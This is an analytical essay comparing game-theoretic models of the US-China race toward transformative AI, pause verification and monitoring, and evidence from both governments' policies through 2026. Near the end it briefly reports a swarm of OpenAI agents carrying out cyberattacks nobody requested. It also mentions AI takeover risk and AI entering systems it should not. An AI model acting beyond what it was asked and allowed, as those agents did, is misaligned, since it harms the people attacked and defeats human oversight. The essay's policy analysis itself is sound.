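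In Roussel and colleagues' original model, the 15 percent risk also determines how much faster a racing state goes, because the state gives up safety for speed. Raising the risk to 30 percent therefore increases the speed advantage too. A mutual pause becomes easier to sustain and can be sustained at a cost of only 0.6. But the cost at which a state would pause alone rises to about 21, because a rival that takes the shortcut is much more likely to win.

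The paper's treatment of uncertainty is also open to question. It describes the variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and finds that more of it makes pausing more attractive. But in the paper's formulas, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so one of them always succeeds. The variable actually measures how much luck affects who wins. When luck matters more, a state gives up less of its chance of winning by being careful. Doubling the variable lowers the cost needed for a mutual pause between evenly matched states from 1.6 to 0.8. A government that doubted superintelligence was possible might also have less reason to hurry, but the model doesn't show this.

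A choice only between racing and pausing leaves out most of what governments could do. Roussel and colleagues defend it by arguing that governments choose between a few broad policies, but they suggest adding a third option, continued development with more attention to safety. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which Gan examines, took such a middle course. Six companies agreed to safety controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on how fast they develop AI.

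Slowing AI development could reduce the danger considerably, even without a complete halt. In Gan's model of three AI companies, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. A common rule that delayed them by no more than a year would reduce it to 47 percent. Governments that would never accept a halt might accept such a delay. But a delay would be harder to enforce than a halt, because a state could speed up a little at a time without clearly breaking its promise.

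### Racing towards an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the prospect of a larger disaster would not slow the race. Suppose two states can each deploy AGI, and it has a 60 percent chance of working safely. If it works, it is worth 100 to the first state to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deploying it lowers a state's payoff by 10, and a failure lowers both states' payoffs by 200 each.

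A state that deploys first can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10, or −30. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −80. It therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. If a failure cost 400 instead of 200, the figures would be −110 and −160, and deploying first would still be better by 50. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, because the expected cost of disaster appears on both sides of the comparison and drops out.

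Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values for the technology at which a state would deploy it to be first despite expecting a loss. In the example, the region runs from about 17 to 150. Doubling the loss from a failure extends it to 283.

In this calculation, Tan deliberately omits the possibility that neither state deploys, which would give both of them 0. Abraham and colleagues study the decision to start racing, whereas Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy if the state waits. Tan's conclusion is correct under that assumption. But a state choosing between −30 and −80 would agree to wait if it could be sure that its rival was waiting too. In Tan's model, more time spent on safety research also raises the chance of safe deployment, so both states could gain from the delay.

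Tan makes the same assumption when contrasting the AI race with nuclear deterrence. Tan argues that in a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, because a state that holds its fire survives. This takes for granted that the other side holds its fire too. Tan treats AI differently on the grounds that nobody could retaliate against a state that had successfully deployed AGI. If the loser could still sabotage the winner's systems or use its own nuclear weapons, the two cases would be more alike.

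Tan also shows how fear of disaster can speed up a race. Suppose a state believes that its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. It now expects to lose 100 instead of 80 if it lets the rival go first, so the advantage of deploying first rises from 50 to 70. If a failure meant a loss of 400, the advantage would be 90. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium". Both governments could believe they are the safer developer, though they can't both be right, and each might then treat a warning about AI as a reason to deploy first.

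Tan's players are states, but one proposed remedy, making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm, suits companies better. No court could collect such a sum from the United States or China. Sharing the technology's value would work for both states and companies. If the second state received 30 percent of it, the advantage of deploying first in the original example would fall from 50 to 14. With an equal split, neither state would want to bear the cost of going first.

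Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies, but theirs depends on the number of competitors. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed. Once the number of competitors passes a critical level, the expected value to a company of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the companies still race.

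Wioletta Dziuda explains why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The same applies to states, because a country can't escape a global catastrophe that its rival causes. The critical number is harder to apply to states. Two states are probably too few to reach it, but if each government lets several laboratories compete, the number of laboratories may matter more than the number of states.

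Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of competitors. When there are few, the risk falls because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number, the risk rises. A government that subsidised AI in the hope of making it safer would therefore need to know how many companies were competing.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer programme, because its rivals then slow down too. But this response could be quite limited. In Gan's three-company model, if one company almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls only 27 percent as much as it would if all three followed the same rule. States might respond even less favourably. In Roussel and colleagues' Subversion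 outcome, the laggard keeps racing after the leader has paused.

### The contest and the harm to others

Competing companies hurry partly because they want to win and partly because most of the harm from an accident would fall on others. Gan tries to separate these motives by comparing the race with a case where all three companies follow the common rule that maximises their joint profits. Under that rule, development would take 69 months instead of 18.

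| What changes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the companies race | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins | 12% |
| Each company counts all the harm its own research causes | 33% |
| Both, through a common rule | 6% |

On its own, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, while making companies count the harm to others closes 61 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 percent because each motive strengthens the other. A company that counts only a third of the harm it causes acts as if the benefits of speed, including the prize, were three times as large. If Gan removes the contest after making companies count the harm, that step closes only the remaining 39 percent. Averaging the two orders gives 65 percent for the contest and 35 percent for ignoring harm to others.

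The contest explains less of the haste if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the haste on average, slightly less than companies' disregard for harm to others. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, and chooses the strength of the contest to produce that result. The figures therefore estimate how much of this assumed haste comes from each motive, but not how strong the contest really is.

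States have both motives. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores the people its programme endangers abroad, much as a company ignores harm to its competitors. But if two states had equally much to lose, each would count half of the total harm instead of a third. The contest could also be fiercer, because a company that loses in Gan's model keeps its existing business, while a defeated state might also suffer the penalty L. The contest probably explains more of states' haste than of companies', though Gan does not calculate this.

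Better safety research may lose part of its benefit in such a race, because companies use some of the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company puts into safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. With the same 25 percent under a common rule, the chance would be 4 percent.

In the RAND model, a safety breakthrough can even leave both countries worse off. With B at 60 and a danger of 12, two countries that trust each other hold back and get 80 each. If a breakthrough cuts the danger to 6, the gain of 8 from accelerating alone exceeds the risk. The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and each country ends up with 74. If they had already been racing, the breakthrough would have raised each country's payoff from 68 to 74. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when only fear of the technology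 keeps countries from racing.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the danger is already large enough to make restraint stable. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. A state that builds alone is certain to be first, so it risks a disaster but not defeat. If the chance of disaster is d and its cost is D, building alone is worthwhile only if

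(1 − d)V > dD.

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning would be good, mutual restraint is an equilibrium whenever the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the chance only has to be above 1 percent. L does not matter here, as in the patent race with a penalty, because a state cannot be defeated while its rival is also holding back.

Abraham and colleagues assume instead that one of the two countries will develop AGI whatever they do. A country that holds back then has a 50% chance of losing even if its rival also holds back, so L can give it a reason to accelerate. The table shows, for each assumption, the chance of disaster above which mutual restraint is an equilibrium when V is 100 and the harm from a disaster is 900. The right-hand column keeps x at 0.3 and sets c to 900 times the chance of disaster.

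| Penalty L | Nobody arrives if both hold back | Somebody arrives anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 4% |
| 500 | 10% | 13% |

The two sides therefore disagree about what would happen if both states held back. If restraint keeps superintelligence from being built, neither state has a reason to abandon it out of fear of losing. If restraint only makes superintelligence arrive later and more safely, a large enough penalty for losing can turn the race back into a prisoner's dilemma. Many proposals call for the second kind of restraint. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, would have the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. As the restart approached, each government would again have to consider who would win.

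But restraint isn't always harder when someone is certain to develop the technology. When the penalty is small, the right-hand column shows that less danger is needed to justify restraint than in the middle one. A country that accelerates alone in the RAND model raises its chance of winning only from 50 to 70 percent, whereas in the LessWrong model it goes from having no superintelligence to being certain of getting it first. The case for restraint therefore depends as much on how far hurrying improves a country's chances as on whether anyone will develop the technology.

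People also disagree about how bad a disaster would be compared with victory. The post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", and to another advocate of racing, who thought agreement would require a chance of doom well above 50 percent. The second view would be correct if a disaster were exactly as bad as victory would be good, but most people would surely consider extinction much worse. A reader of the post objected that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a chance to live far longer, and so value victory enormously. The post's evidence is mostly about the heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more but would not decide whether to sign a treaty.

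*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, does start from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. Decisive new weapons, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike and repeated play all make the rivalry worse. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repetition can help to sustain restraint. This restraint depends on the threat of later punishment, which deters little if the first attack leaves the victim unable to respond.

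Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous technology are taken into account. Root and the LessWrong post give their games different names, but in both, a large enough shared danger can make restraint worthwhile. Tan, by contrast, assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless.

A common argument against a pause, which Roussel and colleagues quote from the American Enterprise Institute, is that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That would be an equally good reason not to stop alone in a prisoner's dilemma and in a coordination game, so it does not help to settle which game the states are in. To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, an advocate of racing would have to argue that the United States should continue even if China had verifiably stopped.

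## What each side knows about its rival and the finishing line

No government today can be sure that a rival has stopped its AI research, or know how far the rival has come or how much research remains before anyone reaches transformative AI. All three uncertainties affect what another month of effort is worth, though they don't always give a government reason to hurry.

### Where the threshold lies

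In Stafford and Trager's model, the next discovery always has a 10 percent chance of being TAI, so past failures don't change what another month of research is worth. A government could just as reasonably be sure that one of the next thirty discoveries will be TAI but have no idea which. The first then has a 3 percent chance, and if 25 fail, the next has a 20 percent chance, so this government has more reason to hurry the longer the search goes on. A more sceptical government might think there is an even chance that no discovery will ever be TAI, and otherwise accept the model's 10 percent. It would have less reason to hurry as failures mounted, because it would give the first discovery a 5 percent chance, the eleventh 2.6 percent if the first ten failed, and the twenty-first 1.1 percent if the first twenty failed.

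A rival's success is also evidence about how hard the threshold is to reach. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model by Choi in which neither firm knows how hard the first stage of a project is. One firm's success helps the other by suggesting that the stage is easy. The firm that is now behind is less likely to win, but it has more reason to think the project can succeed. The Soviet Union reacted to Hiroshima in this way. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) mentions a recent case from business. OpenAI reported that it had started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

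Failures are harder for rivals to learn about. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models two companies investigating whether a technology is feasible, where neither can see whether the other has made a breakthrough or quit. A company might fall behind without noticing, or "win" a race for something that can't work after its rival has found this out and left. A government that raced only out of fear could likewise keep funding its program to guard against a rival that wasn't racing, as the Allies did when they feared a German atomic bomb.

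### How far the rival has come

More effort changes the outcome most when a race is close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, a little extra speed raises a state's chance of winning in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its current chance. That product is 0.25 when p is 50 percent, 0.09 when p is 10 or 90 percent, and 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent. A state that doesn't know its rival's position has to average over these cases. Extra speed would become more valuable to it if it learned that the race was close, and less valuable if it learned that it was far ahead or far behind.

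In their model, speed comes at the expense of safety. Each state starts with a capability between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its speed is its capability minus that level. The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both. A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus a quantity they call enmity, so enmity equals the stakes, V + L. When the stakes are 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a state as a disaster.

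The size of the advantage from a small lead depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A state that is ahead by d in speed wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)). If two states are equally capable and know it, these payoffs lead each to choose a safety level of

2 / [m(V + L)],

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. The table shows the results for stakes of 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster between states that know they are level |
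|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 26% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found earlier that knowing more about rivals' abilities can make a race more dangerous. They assumed that the fastest team always wins, which amounts to infinite decisiveness. Under that assumption, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 2 and stakes of 1, the formulas of Emery-Xu and colleagues give a 42 percent chance of disaster if both capabilities are public and 33 percent if each state knows only its own. With stakes of 0.2, the figures are 10 and 12 percent, so openness is slightly safer. If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety in these examples, because cutting corners is too unlikely to change who wins.

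Emery-Xu and colleagues add that openness becomes safer as decisiveness falls, even when the stakes are high. In their simulation with stakes of 0.9, the switch comes at an m of about 6. States that know they are level take enormous risks when a tiny lead wins the race, but they quickly become careful once luck matters more. Secrecy slows this adjustment, because a weak state that can't tell how strong its rival is keeps cutting corners out of fear. Whatever the states know, the race is more dangerous if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster.

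One paper concludes that states should disclose their capabilities early in a race, when progress is uncertain, but that secrecy is safer in the final stages. This advice is hard to follow in a race to an unknown threshold, because governments couldn't tell when the final stages had begun.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues use are only suggestive. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with a large, hidden gap, and the race to launch a satellite as one with a small, public gap. But the two races were closely linked. Sputnik, the first satellite, was launched in the same month as Khrushchev's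 boast, on a version of the new Soviet missile. The same American fears drove both races, so it is hard to attribute their different results to what each side knew.

States can also choose what to reveal, which this model leaves out. Ding studies this choice for AI laboratories. A laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own model can warn others so that they can protect themselves, but a competitor may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead. The competitor then works faster if it thinks it can catch up, and loses interest if it thinks it can't. Leading laboratories therefore keep quiet more often when others could still catch up, and outsiders can't safely assume that a silent laboratory isn't making progress.

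If the laboratory gives warnings only to prevent an accident, its warnings still reduce the expected risk of one, because it would stay silent if they didn't. This may not hold if outsiders reward the laboratory for giving warnings. A government would also worry that a warning might provoke sabotage.

### Whether the rival would stop

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and try to explain why such an agreement is so hard to reach. They model firms and mention states only in a footnote, as a possible application.

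Two developers advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can start again. Each earns more the further it has come and less the further its rival has come. While either is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both incomes. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. A developer whose rival has stopped keeps advancing as long as this raises its income at a higher percentage rate than the hazard rate of a disaster.

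If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, the technology ends up between two limits. It advances at least as far as a developer would take it if its rival had never left the starting point, and no further than the point where a developer would stop if it expected its rival to stop there too. Beyond that upper limit, advancing alone isn't worthwhile, so a developer that stops can count on the other to stop too.

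In one example, better technology raises a developer's income at a rate of 30 percent per period, and taking market share from a level rival adds another 50 percent. The hazard rate starts at 20 percent per period and grows at 40 percent. The limits are then about 1.9 and 3.5 periods. Without the contest for market share, both developers would stop after 1.0 periods.

If a developer stops and its rival is slow to learn of it, the developer falls behind in the meantime, and the rival could still cause a disaster. If the delay is long enough, each side does best to race forever if its rival does too, and disaster is then certain.

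But if the technology is very dangerous, endless racing is self-enforcing only when a stop would go unnoticed for a very long time. In another of the paper's examples, the hazard rate is 1 per period, or a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year if a period is a year. A stop would then have to go unnoticed for more than 15 years on average. Stopping together is worth 10 times a developer's current annual income, while racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times. Even a small chance that the rival will notice in time therefore justifies stopping, so two developers that fully trusted each other's judgment would have little need for inspectors.

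Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each developer thinks the other may never stop. Trust is the probability each assigns to its rival being willing to stop. With low trust, nobody stops. With middling trust, both may stop at the same moment or both may race forever, depending on what each expects. With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile if the other seems likely to hold out, so they can't both be certain to race forever. The table gives the boundaries between these levels of trust, calculated from their formulas for the same example, again counting a period as a year.

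| Average delay before a rival notices a stop | Below this trust, nobody stops | Above this trust, endless racing is no longer self-enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 15 months | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Two developers with 10 percent trust could stop together if the delay were two years, but they would be certain to race to disaster if it were 15 months. At six months, stopping together would again be possible. If both were in fact willing to stop, the chance that neither ever did would be at most 59 percent with the six-month delay and at most 20 percent with instant detection.

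Faster detection at first makes it harder for both developers to stop, because waiting for proof becomes less dangerous. If they plan to stop on the same day, each would rather continue until it has seen the other stop. When proof takes years, waiting for it is too dangerous, but when it takes 15 months, both wait and neither stops. If detection is very fast, they don't need to stop together. One can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

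The trust levels in the table are low because the technology is so dangerous. With a hazard rate of 0.6 a year, the required trust would be 13 percent even with instant detection. The model also assumes that states cannot restart their programmes, though in practice they could. Fudenberg and Koh note that if restarting is possible, rivals' threats to resume could sustain a race beyond the upper limit or persuade both to stop well before it.

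### How long inspectors have

Countries can continue building data centres during a pause in AI research. In the main scenario of Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power doubles every six months during a pause between two countries, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower would need twelve months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The visible gap between the countries would stay the same throughout. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would therefore be quick enough to detect a programme that began on the first day of the pause before the follower caught up, but not one that began a year later.

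As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. The table shows how long an agreement can last under different conditions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
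| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |

Plan A's five-year pause would outlast all of these agreements. Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, but the point about computing power doesn't depend on them. A more serious objection is that being overtaken may not matter. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule after 36 months and still finish first, in month 39.6. The follower would gain only if it could use its temporary lead before the leader finished.

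Deterring a country from cheating also takes much less monitoring than reassuring its rival. At the start of Gan's pause, a 32 percent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for. A government that trusted its rival to weigh the odds calmly might accept the lower level of monitoring, but one that feared for its survival probably would not.

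### What governments can see today

For its fear of L to subside, a government would have to know that its rival was not advancing and that it would learn of any change in time to respond, though it wouldn't have to know where the threshold lies. This would require tracking the rival's chips, experiments and unreleased models.

Large collections of chips are the easiest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, using mostly public sources, has located 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and identified the companies that own about 78 percent. Epoch looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more. New chips would be easier to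 track than existing ones because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors.

Research is much harder to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A satellite can reliably spot only projects with over a thousand times that much. Spies or whistleblowers might still discover a secret project, because testing such ideas at full scale takes far more chips and perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. But AI systems are doing more of the research, and they are easier to copy and harder to find than people.

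Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, some of which aren't ready for use. One of the 28 is a short-notice inspection of any site, which the host country can't refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such inspections, but no country has ever asked for one.

Governments can test the models a rival releases, but the rival's laboratories may have much better ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. A government can't rely on laboratories to make such announcements, especially if, as Ding argues, those with the most valuable leads are the most likely to keep quiet.

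A government can therefore be fairly confident that its rival has no enormous hidden data centre. Satellite images don't show what the rival is training in the known ones, though inspectors could find out if the rival let them in. Nobody has a comparable way to rule out a small team with a better algorithm, so a government that expected to lose everything to such a team might keep racing even under a well-verified limit on chips.

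## Whether governments act as if they were in this race

A government can give speeches about winning the AI race without spending or giving up anything, so its spending and sacrifices are better evidence of what it believes.

A government that expected a very large prize (V) and a very large penalty (L) would spend heavily on anything likely to change who arrives first. American output is about $30 trillion a year. If Washington valued the stakes at one year's output, it should be willing to pay up to $300 billion for a programme that raised its chance of winning by one percentage point. Such a government would guard its methods, since leaks would shorten its lead, and it would keep chips from its rival even when its own companies lost sales. It would also accept more danger than usual. If Stafford and Trager are right, it would offer to share technology only when the gap between it and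 its rival was neither too small nor too large.

Governments would do much of this in an ordinary rivalry too. They kept jet engine designs secret and subsidised chip factories long before they worried about transformative AI. The useful evidence is conduct that fits only one of the two explanations.

### Washington wants the biggest AI industry

In July 2025 the White House published a 28-page plan, *Winning the Race*. Its three pillars were faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security (The Washington Times, 2025). The administration wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits (text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*).

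That prize is for being the biggest, so a country could win it without reaching any threshold first. The plan also encouraged American companies to release open models and to export complete packages of AI technology to allies. Both policies make sense for a country that wants customers around the world, but much less sense for one that expects the first superintelligence to decide the whole contest.

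By June 2026 officials were talking more about losing. Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). Two days later Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race", and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. All three men expressed a strong fear of L, but none named a point at which the race would be over.

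The federal budget shows little sign of that fear. The US government spent $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in 2025, about 0.01 percent of national output, while the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent at its peak. American private investment in AI came close to the Manhattan Project's share in 2024, at $109 billion. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. Low public spending is therefore weak evidence that officials don't believe the winner would gain much. They may think that companies are already moving as fast as money allows, and the $3.3 billion excludes military AI.

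US policy on chips is harder to reconcile with a race. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, an older but still powerful chip, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The Commerce Department put this into effect in January 2026 with a rule that export applications would be reviewed case by case instead of being presumptively refused. Sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China were still not allowed.

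If such sales earned the United States $10 billion and raised China's chance of arriving first by one percentage point, a government that knowingly accepted the trade would be valuing the stakes at less than $1 trillion, about twelve days of American output. Such a low value is hard to reconcile with Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won.

Supporters of the sales, including David Sacks, argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep using them, which leaves Huawei, China's main chip designer, with fewer customers and less money to catch up. If they are right, the sales might even lower China's chance of winning the race. But their argument concerns a long contest between industries. If transformative AI were two or three years away, the chips China could use now would matter far more than Huawei's lost sales.

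Many in Congress want tighter controls. Mast sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in November 2026 Dario Amodei was asking for that bill and two others, one on chip security and one on chipmaking equipment.

At other times the government has acted as if a few models were too dangerous to share with anyone. Its June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to switch off its two best models worldwide, affected allies as well as China. But fear of cyberattacks could explain the order just as well as belief in a milestone. The government also labeled Anthropic, one of the country's leading developers, a supply chain risk, which it would have had good reason not to do if it were desperate to reach transformative AI first.

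The administration's main step on safety was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also covers protection against AI entering systems it should not, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). In December, Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the year to form safety teams and hire outside auditors.

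The companies accepted no limit on the pace of development, and Trump promised to support the rapid building of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government racing for a milestone might well accept audits and refuse delay, but so might one that just wanted growth and disliked regulation. The Accord therefore doesn't help much to show which kind of government this is.

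### What Beijing says it wants

China's best-known target comes from the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which its State Council published in 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By 2030, the core AI industry was also to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, and related industries more than 10 trillion. China announced that it meant to lead, but it measured leadership partly by the size of its industry and named no capability that would end the race.

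Later targets have mostly been for adoption. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, China's State Council called for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

On this evidence, many analysts think the two countries are running different races. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. He writes that Beijing takes many of the dangers of AI more seriously than Washington does, and that it has set up a formal system of regulation and pressed employers to slow job losses. But he says it has no intention of slowing its own research, and it responds to American worries about runaway AI by saying that America is free to slow down.

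Beijing's handling of chips supports this reading. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Washington had just cleared for sale to China. A government that expected the race to end within a few years would have taken every useful chip it could get. Beijing was willing to go slower for a while to depend less on American suppliers later.

China's many open-weight models are further evidence of this. A state that thought the whole prize depended on guarding its secrets would not let companies give away some of their best work. But a laggard gives up less than a leader by publishing, and it gains users who might otherwise pay the leader.

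The opposing case also draws on Chinese documents. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the standard Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and translators disagree about which the Politburo meant. A month later, Beijing's city government published measures to promote it. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed practical applications of AI but also told the country to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software. Some Chinese companies are more explicit. DeepSeek says its aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has laid out a path to superintelligence.

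Another, simpler objection to the marathon theory is that a country short of the best chips would emphasise adoption whatever it thought of AGI, because adoption is where it can win. China's present policy would look much the same whether it was a choice or a response to scarcity. The marathon theory would be much stronger if China gained plentiful chips and still put most of its effort into using AI in factories and hospitals.

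China also wants to keep some of its AI technology at home. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for companies that want to release open-source models. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The government seems to be preparing to protect a few valuable technologies while its companies keep winning foreign users, rather than preparing to conceal its AI work before a final push for transformative AI.

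The documents show that Beijing wants to lead in AI and to use it everywhere, but not that its leaders expect one breakthrough to decide the outcome. American planners who assume that Chinese leaders expect this are attributing their own estimates of the payoffs to them.

### How far apart the two countries are

In January 2026, Epoch AI published a measurement of the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI combined results from many benchmarks into a single capability score, then counted the months between an American model first reaching each level and a Chinese model matching it. Since 2023 the delay had averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen.

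More recent figures are only estimates by interested parties. Bessent gave his estimate of three to six months in April 2026, while defending the administration's record. In November Amodei wrote, while explaining the downsides of a delay, that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

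Epoch's method compares only released models, so it misses any that laboratories keep for their own research. It also doesn't measure which country is better at using AI in factories or armies. And if progress speeds up, a gap that stays at seven months can become a larger gap in power, because models improve more in that time.

The gap in resources is wider. In May 2025 the United States had five times as much GPU cluster performance as China. Segal reports that American organisations produced forty notable models in 2024 and Chinese ones fifteen, but that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers. According to Stanford University's AI Index, Chinese private investment in AI was $9.3 billion in 2024, a twelfth of the American figure. This comparison overstates the American lead because it leaves out Chinese state funds and much of large companies' internal spending.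 In February 2025 Alibaba alone promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years.

China has stayed within about a year of the frontier with far fewer chips and much less private money. One explanation is that followers can copy the leader, as in Gan's model, where copying accounted for most of the follower's early progress. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay.

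### Slowing down by no more than the lead

The most prominent recent proposal for slowing down came from a company that would itself have to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

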